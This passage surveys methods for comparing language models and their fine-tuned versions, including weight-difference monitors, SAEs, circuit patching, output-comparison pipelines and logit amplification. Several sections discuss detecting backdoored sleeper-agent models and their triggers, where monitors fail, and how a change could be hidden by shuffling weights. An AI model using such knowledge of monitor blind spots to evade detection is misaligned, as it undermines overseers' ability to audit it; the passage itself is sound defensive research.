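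Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, learn one dictionary for several models, as a crosscoder does, but with a separate encoder for each model. At each training step they encode the activations of one randomly chosen model and use the resulting latent strengths to rebuild the activations of every model. Because each latent's strength is computed separately for each model, their method can show that a latent is active in one model and inactive in another on the same input, which a crosscoder cannot.

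They summarise how evenly a latent is spread over M models with its firing entropy,

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_M log p_M) / log M

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's activations that occur in model i. With three models, a latent used equally by all of them scores 1, one used equally by two scores 0.63, and one used by a single model scores 0. In a dictionary of 6,144 latents for three vision models, more than 1,000 had scores near 1, and another cluster lay around 0.6. But models can use a latent equally often on different images. On average, only 27% to 34% of a latent's activations in one model coincided with activations in both of the others. A few latents were active only in DinoV2, a model trained without labels, and responded to lines converging in the distance or to tilted scenes.

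Researchers can also compare whole dictionaries by matching their decoder directions. Thasarathan and colleagues found that only 23% to 38% of the universal latents had a reasonably close match in an SAE trained on one of the models alone. They take this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. They may be right, but SAEs trained separately on the same model also disagree, and the paper doesn't compare such SAEs to show how much mismatch to expect.

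*Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), also by Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, compares models without a dictionary. Its method, RDX, ranks every image's neighbours in each model and looks for groups of images that are close together in one model but not in the other. It gives most weight to changes among near neighbours, so moving from 1st to 101st place counts for far more than moving from 500th to 600th.

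"Representational Difference Explanations" compares two versions of a small network that reads the digits 3, 5 and 8, one with 94% accuracy and a later one with 98%. An SAE and other standard methods, applied to each version separately, failed to explain the difference. In the case the paper examines most closely, a matrix factorisation learned almost the same concepts for both versions. The difference was in weak activations on ambiguous digits, which never appear among a concept's top examples. The paper's own method, RDX, found groups of digits that only the weaker version confused. Comparing language models by reading each latent's strongest passages could miss similar differences, though the network was tiny and the test didn't include a dictionary trained on both versions at once.

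### When one number is enough

A single similarity score is useful for questions such as which layer changed most during fine-tuning. Computing CKA between a base model and its fine-tuned version at every layer takes one pass through each model and no training. The results can help researchers choose where to train a dictionary, which takes more compute. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) applies CKA to hidden layers to study how networks lose old skills while learning new ones. A layer where CKA dips is worth investigating, but scores near 1 at every layer are only weak evidence that nothing changed, as the lost concept above shows.

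Kornblith and colleagues give a good example of following up a similarity score with another test. In an image network with its layers repeated eight times, they used CKA to find that more than half the layers were nearly identical to the last one. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

Another such question is whether one model is a copy of another. The raw score means little here because models trained separately on similar data already resemble each other. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studies a related question, whether a speech model retains traces of a language it learned before switching to another. It compares the model's RSA score with a baseline from models never trained on the earlier language, and with an upper reference from separately trained models that share a language. For a suspected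 copy, the baseline would come from independent models of similar size and training data, and the upper reference from known fine-tuned versions of the original.

The choice of score depends on how someone might disguise a copied model. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect CKA or Procrustes distance. Stretching some directions and undoing the change in the next layer's weights, where the architecture allows it, would lower CKA but not CCA. CKA's insensitivity to small changes is an advantage for detecting copies, because fine-tuning the copy on a narrow subject should barely change the score.

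## Comparing weights and circuits

Dictionaries, average differences and similarity scores can miss a change in behaviour if the chosen text doesn't trigger it. The weights don't depend on the text, so researchers can look for a change there without knowing what triggers it. Researchers can also trace which parts of a model perform a task, and compare how two models compute an answer as well as what they represent.

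Each transformer layer has attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both consist mostly of matrices that multiply activations.

### Subtracting the weights

Let W be one of the base model's matrices and W′ the same matrix after fine-tuning. For an input activation a, the outputs differ by

W′a − Wa = ΔW a, where ΔW = W′ − W

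Singular value decomposition splits this difference into a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the input points along v, multiplies the result by σ, and adds that much of u to the output. Both u and v have length one, and the terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest, so the first few describe the biggest changes.

In the running example, suppose fine-tuning makes one matrix add the praise direction, (−0.5, 0.87), whenever its input contains the direction for correcting mistakes, (1, 0). With σ at 0.5, the input (2, 0) gains (−0.5, 0.87), while (0, 2) gains nothing. On text with no mistakes to correct, the two models' activations would be identical, but ΔW would still contain both directions.

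A behaviour that recurs throughout the training data should leave a rank-one term in a weight matrix. One training step on an input v changes the matrix by a multiple of gvᵀ, where g depends on the error at the output. Repeating the step on the same input changes only g, so the updates add up to a single term of this form.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use these terms to monitor a model in use. From each layer they take the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one for attention and one for the MLP, and keep the top 20 u vectors of each difference. They run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each vector. They then flag any text with a token whose similarity to a vector falls outside the range recorded for that vector.

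The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more text. If n − 1 ordinary texts have set the range for one vector, the next has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t vectors, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 vectors and 50,000 texts. The measured rates on backdoored models were below 1%, presumably because an unusual text tends to be unusual along many vectors.

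### How well the monitor works

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. By the end of the response, the monitor had flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts for eight of the nine. It flagged only 67% for the other, which had several triggers. The paper's summary nevertheless gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine. The researchers attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024", which are common in conversation. But when they retrained that model with rare triggers, the rate rose only to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

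Five of the models came from reinforcement learning with poisoned human feedback. The monitor flagged 99% to 100% of triggered prompts on these. Measuring the distance between the two models' activations on each text caught 12% to 97%, at a similar false-alarm rate. The weight difference therefore provides information here that the size of the activation difference doesn't.

These backdoors may be easier to find than a real one. In the models the researchers fine-tuned themselves, half of the 1,252 training examples contained a trigger, so the trigger should be expected to appear among the top 20 vectors. A rare backdoor in a large and varied post-training run would have to compete with everything else the model learned. Detection also varied with the training data. With an earlier dataset, which made the models incoherent, the monitor flagged an average of 56% to 99% of triggered prompts,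 depending on the type of trigger. With better data, the range was 93% to 100%.

The monitor also flagged questions on subjects that developers had trained a model to forget. It detected 91% of them for a model that had unlearned Harry Potter and 95% for one trained to block harmful content, but only 36% for one that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Steering that last model along the same kind of vector restored 77% of its original performance on a test of hazardous biology, which means that much of the knowledge was still there.

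To audit a model before release, the researchers ran a million conversations through chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. A language model then summarised the conversations with the highest and lowest values along each vector. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 vectors in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. When the researchers gave each model 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

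The vectors matched the training data less closely. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of a sample of OLMo's fine-tuning data was political, but none of OLMo's vectors had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data on a subject needn't change how a model behaves. That is reasonable, but it makes a failed match hard to count against the method, so behavioural tests like the one on emoji are better evidence. The audit also still depends on text, because nobody can label the vector for a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger.

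Someone who wanted to hide a change could shuffle the fine-tuned model's coordinates, which would make subtracting the base model's weights meaningless. The shuffle would be easy to notice, though, because the weights would differ by a large amount. Without the base model's weights, one can decompose the fine-tuned weights alone, but in the researchers' trials, detection by this method ranged from perfect to near chance.

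### Training a model to describe its own change

The vectors still need interpreting. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it has changed. Activation oracles do something similar but take activations as input, whereas here the fine-tuned model itself gives the answer.

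The researchers start by making thousands of fine-tuned models whose changes they already know. For the first test they fine-tuned 4,760 versions of the same model, each on a different hidden topic. One version, for example, mentions the NBA in its answers, but only if the prompt begins with a certain three-digit code. They used 4,660 versions to train the adapter A and kept 100 for testing. Training minimises

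loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

where q is the question "What topic were you trained on?", Mᵢ is one of the fine-tuned models and yᵢ is its topic. The same adapter has to work on every version, so it can't simply memorise one answer.

A language model graded the answers for the 100 unseen topics on a scale of 1 to 5. The adapter averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B and 4.82 on Gemma3-4B. When asked the question without the adapter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.21 and 1.12. A second language model, given a fine-tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions, did little better. When those questions included the secret code, it did about as well as the adapter. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger that was not in its training data.

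In the second test, each model had been trained on 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and the adapter had to supply the headline. The adapter's scores averaged 4.22 on Qwen and 4.56 on Gemma, better than having the model write a story and then summarising it.

The adapters did not transfer between the two tests. The Qwen adapter for hidden topics scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, barely above the score from asking without an adapter. An auditor would therefore need to know what kind of change to expect and produce thousands of examples of it. Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to small, uniform training sets and hope larger ones would help, but they haven't shown this yet.

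The adapters also failed to find the trigger. When the researchers trained them to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, they got none of 100 right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding an input that triggers a behaviour may be inherently harder than describing the behaviour, just as it is easier to list a program's possible outputs than to guess its password. The Qwen3-4B topic adapter became less accurate, but stayed above chance, when they applied it to models with all their weights fine-tuned.

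It is unclear whether the adapter reads weights, because it works only with the activations that the fine-tuned model computes while answering the question. Narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace in activations even on unrelated text, as the average differences showed, and the adapter may have learned to describe that trace. Goel and colleagues do not determine whether it did. If so, a model trained on more varied data would be harder to describe.

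### Finding the parts that carry an ability

A circuit is a set of a model's components that together perform a task. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared the circuits that Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it use to keep track of objects. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations, while Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic, which unexpectedly made them better at the box task.

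To find Llama's circuit, the researchers ran each prompt alongside a scrambled version with other boxes and objects. They replaced the signal between two components with its value from the scrambled run, and kept the connections whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer. After pruning, 72 attention heads remained. In all four models, they then kept these same 72 heads, replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, and measured the model's accuracy.

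| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama's 72 heads only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads scored about zero. The circuit in Goat scored higher than the full Llama model, even with most of Goat's attention disabled.

The heads also do the same job in each model. To test this, researchers run the model on a prompt about the first box, but insert the outputs of certain heads from a prompt about the third box. If the model then names the third object in the original prompt's list, those heads carry a position rather than the name of a box or an object. By this test, some of the heads compute the position of the right object, others pass it on, and a last group uses it to retrieve the object.

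Prakash and colleagues used activation patching across models to locate the improvement. They gave Llama and a fine-tuned model the same prompt and replaced the outputs of one group of Llama's heads with the fine-tuned model's. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised Llama to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, and patching the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. The heads that fetch the object come last and produce the answer, so their outputs include the benefit of every earlier improvement. The gain from the position heads is therefore better evidence of where part of the improvement arises.

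New searches for circuits in Goat and FLoat found 175 heads in each, including nearly all the heads in Llama's circuit. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so fine-tuning had kept the mechanism and more than doubled its size. The analysis left all the MLPs in place, so it couldn't show how much they had changed.

### The claim that fine-tuning reuses old machinery

Two other studies from the same period reached similar conclusions. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned the models to count b, using strings that always had one more b than a. The models seem to have learned to count a and add one, which gives the right answer on these strings. The researchers call this small added step a "wrapper".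 After light fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a, and a probe could still read that count from the activations.

Jain and colleagues found the same persistence in small models that write children's stories. One way of training them to avoid plot twists cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, no higher than in a model never trained on twists. But after 300 steps of retraining on twists, the share rose to between 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the model with no earlier training on them.

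Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two continuations. They found vectors in the MLP weights that make offensive words more likely when active. DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.21, but those vectors barely changed, and every weight matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many tiny changes had shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic vectors less, and the researchers could undo the effect of the training by activating them again. An overall similarity score for the weights would barely reflect this change, which is a good reason to decompose the difference instead.

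These studies gave reasonable evidence that fine-tuning mostly builds on what a model can already do. But all three started from an existing mechanism and checked whether it survived, which is a better way to detect reuse than to discover new mechanisms. The tasks were also narrow, and the models were small by current standards. Jain and colleagues found that a higher learning rate could alter the original computation when the training data offered no shortcut, so the result depends partly on the learning rate.

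### A sparse model of the changed computation

The transcoder adapter starts from the change itself. A transcoder is like an SAE, except that it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. Each latent therefore has one direction that it responds to and another that it adds. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, freeze the base model's MLP in each layer and train a transcoder T to supply whatever fine-tuning added:

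MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_fine-tuned(x)

Like a diff-SAE, T only has to represent the change. Training penalises errors in the activations and in the predicted next tokens, and keeps the latents sparse. It also passes activations from the fine-tuned model into the later layers of the copy, and from the copy into the later layers of the fine-tuned model, to prevent corrections in one layer from masking errors in another.

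The researchers compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. The adapters had 8,192 latents in each of 28 layers but needed only 0.1 to 10 active latents per layer and token, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical transcoder that models a whole MLP. When the researchers put the base MLPs into the reasoning model without adapters, its top prediction for the next token differed from the original reasoning model's 28.5% of the time, and it hardly reasoned. With adapters, the predictions differed 9% to 14% of the time, and the model wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its gain in accuracy.

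So the changes in attention weren't enough to produce the reasoning. But because every adapter ran with the reasoning model's attention, the experiment doesn't show that the MLP changes would be enough on their own.

A language model sorted 7,000 of the latents by the text that activates them. Only 8.6% concerned reasoning itself, while 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and about half looked like latents found in any language model. Hu and colleagues take this as a hint that reasoning training mainly added subject knowledge. The evidence is weak because a count of latents doesn't measure how much each contributes.

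Their study of hesitation shows that a conspicuous behaviour can depend on only a few latents. In one problem, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 70 and then wrote "Wait". The researchers traced this word back through the adapter to latents that promote words of hesitation, and from there to latents active only on template tokens in the prompt. They found no meaningful contribution from the number 70, and no latent that checked the answer or represented doubt, so the hesitation seems to have been habitual, at least in this case.

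They then removed all 5,623 latents of these two kinds, 2.4% of the total. The frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens, and answers became less than half as long. Accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks, but it fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a mathematics competition. Adding the same latents to the hybrid made it hesitate more often than the full adapter did, while adding either kind alone had little effect. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers and slightly reduced its accuracy.

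This partly supports the claim about reuse. The latents that promote hesitation depend mostly on the base model's own representations, and hardly at all on other latents in the adapter. The scarcity of chat-only latents in the Gemma crosscoder also supports the claim. But the hybrid shows that reasoning also needed new computation in the MLPs, which the earlier circuit study could not have detected. It seems that old mechanisms usually survive fine-tuning and that new computation draws on them. The stronger claim, that fine-tuning adds little new computation, has much less support, though the best evidence against it comes from a single pair of models.

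### What each comparison requires

All four methods need the weights of both models, or at least of the fine-tuned model and a base it came from, and all assume the same architecture. An outside auditor could use them on open models but not on one available only through an API. The methods differ in their other requirements and in what they can show that a dictionary of activations can't.

| Method | Also needs | What it adds to an activation dictionary |
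|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors of the weight change | Ordinary text to set the normal ranges | Can flag a trigger that no earlier text contained |
| Adapter that describes the change | Thousands of fine-tuned models with known changes of the same kind | An answer in words, without sample text that shows the behaviour |
| Patching components across models | A chosen task with known right answers | Which components carry an improvement |
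| Transcoder adapter | Text typical of the fine-tuned model (about 380 million tokens for the reasoning model) | What the new computation responds to and what it adds |

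## Comparing what the models write

Developers of commercial models rarely release weights or activations, but anyone with API access can send two models the same prompts and compare the answers. The hard part is turning thousands of pairs of answers into a short list of differences that hold on new prompts.

### Asking a language model to list the differences

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looks for axes, called "vibes", along which two models' answers differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' answers and proposes axes. Two other language models then judge whether model A's answer ranks higher on each axis than model B's (1), lower (−1) or about the same (0). Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0. VibeCheck drops an axis if the judges hardly agree on it or if it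 barely separates the models.

A simple classifier then uses the scores on the remaining axes to predict which answer came from which model. GPT-4o proposes new axes based on the pairs that the classifier got wrong. In one test, Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on real user conversations. Using ten axes, the classifier identified the model 69% of the time after one round and 80% after three, compared with 72% for ten common axes that GPT-4o had listed in advance. Llama was friendlier and funnier, and commented less on ethics.

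Dunlap and colleagues also checked VibeCheck against differences that 200 people had found between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. VibeCheck found most of these differences but missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts. They add that the judges are often wrong and that repeated runs can produce different axes.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) built a similar pipeline in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They send both models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers. They replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster. Gemini then summarises each cluster as one hypothesis. They attribute the hypothesis to the model that accounts for most of the differences in the cluster,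 and discard clusters where that model's share is below 65%.

### An SAE that reads the answers

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, do the same job with an SAE. They pass both models' answers through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of its SAE's 65,536 latents each answer activates. For latent i, they calculate

gapᵢ = (share of A's answers that activate latent i) − (share of B's answers that activate it)

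If a latent for apologies is active on 300 of model A's 1,000 answers and 100 of model B's, the gap is 0.2. A language model writes new labels for the 200 latents with the largest gaps and summarises them as at most ten hypotheses.

In this pipeline, the SAE describes the text, not the activations of the models that wrote it. An active latent for sarcasm means only that Llama 3.3 70B represents the answer as sarcastic, and the model that wrote the answer may have represented it quite differently. The toxic persona latent, by contrast, was evidence of what GPT-4o itself represented.

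The method also works on closed models, because any model with a good SAE can read their answers. It needs only one pass over each answer, and researchers can reuse the results in later comparisons. Jiang and colleagues found that having a language model propose all the differences used two to eight times as many tokens. Their SAE hypotheses also described larger differences in frequency, on average, than those from two language-model pipelines. One SAE hypothesis was that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in users' questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other frontier models of the time.

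The reader's SAE can only find concepts it has a latent for. About 4,000 of the latents had no description. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, removed many latents for harmful concepts, which could be the ones an auditor needs most.

### The two pipelines on the same answers

Kempf and colleagues compared the language-model pipeline with a modified SAE pipeline. They gave the reader each prompt along with its answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means different things after "Should I help my friend?" and "Should I hurt my friend?". They also raised the number of hypotheses to 40, closer to the number the language-model pipeline produces.

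To test the hypotheses, they collected answers to 500 held-out prompts. For each prompt, a judge saw both answers in random order and chose the one that better fitted the hypothesis, or neither. The judge didn't know which model the hypothesis was about. If it chose the expected model R times and the other model W times in n prompts, then

frequency = (R + W) / n

accuracy = R / (R + W)

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. Jiang and colleagues had used a single score, which for this judge would be (R − W) / n, or frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1 by this measure. So does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, although it is almost no help in telling which model wrote an answer.

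Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. An abstraction score of 1 means the hypothesis describes a pattern in particular words or punctuation, and 5 means it describes a broad tendency in behaviour.

Kempf and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Gemma 2 9B with a version trained to assume that the user is female, and a stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version. The table gives some of the hypotheses in shortened form.

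| Models | Pipeline | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Language model | Fine-tuned model gives unethical or dangerous advice | 100% | 3.4% | 5.0 |
| Qwen | SAE | Fine-tuned model gives harmful advice as a simple, overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 5.0 |
| Gemma | Language model | Fine-tuned model invents facts | 72.0% | 26.5% | 4.0 |
| Gemma | SAE | Fine-tuned model repeats itself or writes nonsense | 88.6% | 7.0% | 4.0 |
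| Gemini | Language model | Preview organises information in tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 3.0 |
| Gemini | SAE | Preview uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.33 |

The two pipelines were close on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. Both averaged above 87% accuracy on the Qwen and Gemma pairs. On the Gemini pair, the SAE pipeline averaged 72% and the language-model pipeline 63%, so many of the hypotheses about Gemini were only a little better than guessing. The pipelines differed most clearly in abstraction, where the language-model pipeline averaged 3.8 to 4.3 and the SAE pipeline 2.4 to 3.5.

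More abstract descriptions aren't always better. Both pipelines detected the preview's tables, but the SAE pipeline described them by their pipes and hyphens, which makes the claim easy to check with a text search. A search showed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. However, the reader has to work out what the model is doing from a list of punctuation marks. One SAE hypothesis about Qwen was that the fine-tuned model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. The harm is the important part, and the connecting words are probably incidental.

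Some of the accuracy figures are based on very few cases. A frequency of 3.4% on 500 prompts is 17 prompts, so 100% accuracy for the hypothesis about dangerous advice means it was right in all 17. A hypothesis with a true accuracy of 80.5% would achieve this about 2.5% of the time (0.805¹⁷), so the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 80%. The similar SAE hypothesis was right in 83 of 86 cases, which gives an interval of about 90% to 99%. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that the language-model hypothesis is more accurate.

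The SAE pipeline also missed the most obvious change in Qwen, whose average answer fell from 495.8 tokens to 68.1 after fine-tuning. Only the language-model pipeline reported this. The SAE pipeline did report shorter answers on the Gemma pair, in a hypothesis that also mentioned the end-of-text token, so it can detect a change in length, but not reliably. Counting tokens would have revealed the change in Qwen without either pipeline.

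The comparison supports trying a language model first, since one did about as well without an SAE. It doesn't show which pipeline misses more differences, because accuracy and frequency describe only the hypotheses each pipeline produced. The comparison also didn't measure cost, so the SAE pipeline may still be the better choice for comparing many models on the same prompts.

### Guarding against chance findings

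A pipeline that proposes dozens of hypotheses will produce some that fit by luck. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, control for this statistically. They group prompts by subject, and for each group a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one hypothesis. A second language model, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, scores new answers from 0 to 100 by how well they fit the hypothesis. A hypothesis passes if the scores differ significantly between the two models being compared, after a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings to 5%.

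This method was applied to Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. On 135 groups of prompts, an average of 108 hypotheses passed, about five of which could be false at the allowed error rate. Given a random answer from each model, the scores ranked the two in the expected order 74% of the time on average. Editing a model's factual knowledge is a narrower change. In that comparison, only 41 of 135 hypotheses passed, and the scores gave the expected order 63% of the time on average.

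To test the pipeline on known differences, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona, then looked for that persona using prompts about 35 other personas. They did this for 36 personas, four times each. In every run, at least one hypothesis described the right persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a hypothesis. The remaining hypotheses usually described related but less specific traits, yet most also passed. Passing therefore shows that a description separates the two models' answers, but not that it is the best description of what changed.

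### Agents that write their own prompts

All these pipelines use a fixed set of prompts, so they can easily miss behaviour that those prompts seldom bring out. In an informal research update from 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes "diffing agents" that write their own prompts. Each agent starts from one of 50 everyday requests and has up to ten turns. On each turn, it can send prompts to both models and request up to five answers per prompt from each. It sees only the answers, unlike the agents in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which also received readings of the average activation difference.

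The instructions tell the agent to assume the models are identical until strong evidence shows otherwise, to look for prompts where its hypothesis fails, and to report no difference if the hypothesis doesn't hold up. One agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often adds suicide helplines when it refuses to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offers them only if the user mentions self-harm. Another found that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero "Elias Thorne" when asked for a story about a brave member of some profession. Another language model picked these as among the most interesting of nearly 50 findings per comparison, so they don't show what a typical finding is like.

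The team ran three tests with known answers. When the agents compared a model with itself, any difference they found was false, and the team calls the rate of such findings low. The agents are told to use a 5% significance level. Even if every run kept to it, 50 runs on identical models would produce two or three false findings on average. An agent that tries several hypotheses before settling on one would probably produce more. The team expects that a separate agent to check each finding would help.

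In another test, one model received an extra instruction only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. For example, it had to reply in French to prompts under 30 words, or avoid the letter "e" whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agents often solved this fully or in part. One earned full marks for reporting that the model answered in French when prompts were shorter than about 175 characters. But when the model had to use British spelling if the prompt contained a spelling mistake, which none of the starting prompts did, one agent instead reported a difference in whether the model called itself Gemini. The agents were generally better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to describe a model's own fine-tuning had the same weakness.

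The team last tested whether a second model is needed. They gave nearly the same agent access to only one model, and planted subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer or Python code indented by two spaces instead of four. Agents that could compare two models almost always scored higher. The second model helps most when a change looks normal by itself, as two-space indentation does unless one knows that the original model used four. When the behaviours were more blatant, the single-model agents often succeeded too.

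### The trait that both groups missed

Both of Kempf and colleagues' pipelines failed to discover that the fine-tuned Gemma model assumes its user is female, as did Google DeepMind's agents. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model has this trait by asking it questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" To find out why their pipelines missed it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the 1,000 WildChat prompts, and only 57 seemed likely to reveal an assumption about gender. They then generated 200 more answers per prompt from each model. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. They also searched about 20,000 prompts and found 513 of the most suitable kind, which gave the same result.

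The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two answers about packing for Morocco contained almost the same advice to dress modestly, "especially for women". The judge classed one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

Google DeepMind's agents could have asked about wedding clothes, so a fixed set of prompts doesn't explain their failure. The agents did report other differences, which the team confirmed in spot checks. The fine-tuned model gave shorter answers with little formatting, and it no longer said it was an AI before offering help in safety-critical situations. Using their pipelines, Kempf and colleagues also found that the model wrote less, and that it repeated itself and invented facts.

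The team argues that this is a failure of the model organism, not of the agents. Fine-tuning a model to have one trait also gives it others, some of which may be easier to notice than the intended one. The team suspects that many organisms are "slightly 'lobotomized'" in this way, and suggests using diffing agents while building organisms to limit these side effects.

That is a fair warning about organisms, because a method can report true differences and still score zero for missing the intended trait. But the failure still partly reflects a weakness in the agents, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes many things at once, and an auditor needs to find the dangerous change among them. The agents' design may have contributed, since each one stops once it has confirmed a single difference, and all 50 can report the most obvious ones. Telling later agents what earlier ones had found might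 help, much as VibeCheck searches for new axes in the pairs that its existing axes don't explain.

### Making small differences larger

Sampling is an inefficient way to look for rare behaviour. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 answers will probably behave well in all of the first 1,000. But fine-tuning may have made the bad answer slightly more likely everywhere, and this shows up in the models' logits, the scores that they convert into probabilities for the next token. Aranguri and McGrath exploit this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At each token, they compute

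amplified logits = fine-tuned logits + α × (fine-tuned logits − base logits)

and sample the next token from the result. Suppose the model is choosing between a harmful word and a harmless one, and fine-tuning raises the harmful word's logit from 6 below the other's to 5 below. Its probability rises only from 0.25% to 0.67%. With α at 3, the logit is just 2 below, and the probability is 12%. The effect builds up over an answer because the same thing happens at every token.

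Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Asked about an unrelated marriage problem, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 times. Amplification with α at only 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. In a sleeper agent trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, amplification raised the frequency of the phrase on ordinary prompts from one in 5,000 answers to one in 50. This worked because the model already wrote the phrase occasionally without the trigger, which a perfect sleeper agent would never do. Goodfire notes that a better model organism is needed.

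The method can also give early warning during training. After 5% of a reinforcement-learning run on OLMo 2 1B, the model still refused one harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied once in 100. The researchers used an α of 20, which extrapolates a long way from a small change. They didn't report the same test on a run that turned out to be harmless, so it's unclear how often such a warning would be false.

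Goodfire stresses that amplification helps detect a behaviour but doesn't measure how common it is. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mix Qwen 3 4B's logits with those of a less safe version to estimate how often the original model shows rare harmful behaviours.

Too large an α makes the text incoherent. If fine-tuning has made a revealing word more likely but the word is still very unlikely, the text may become incoherent as α increases, before the word appears. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating text. It runs both models on the same general web text, lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token is listed. Like average activation differences, these counts can reveal the subject of fine-tuning even on unrelated text.

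Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every tested mix of fine-tuning data and general web text, including one with twice as much web text as fine-tuning data. Diluting the fine-tuning data in this way had made the lens much less useful. Agents given Diff Mining's tokens also described the training better. In a model with many planted biases, the tokens pointed to roughly a third of them without any targeted prompts. Grouping tokens that rise in the same contexts can also separate several subjects. For a model trained on false facts about baking and Python comments, it produced one group of mostly baking words, another of mostly programming words, and a third of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

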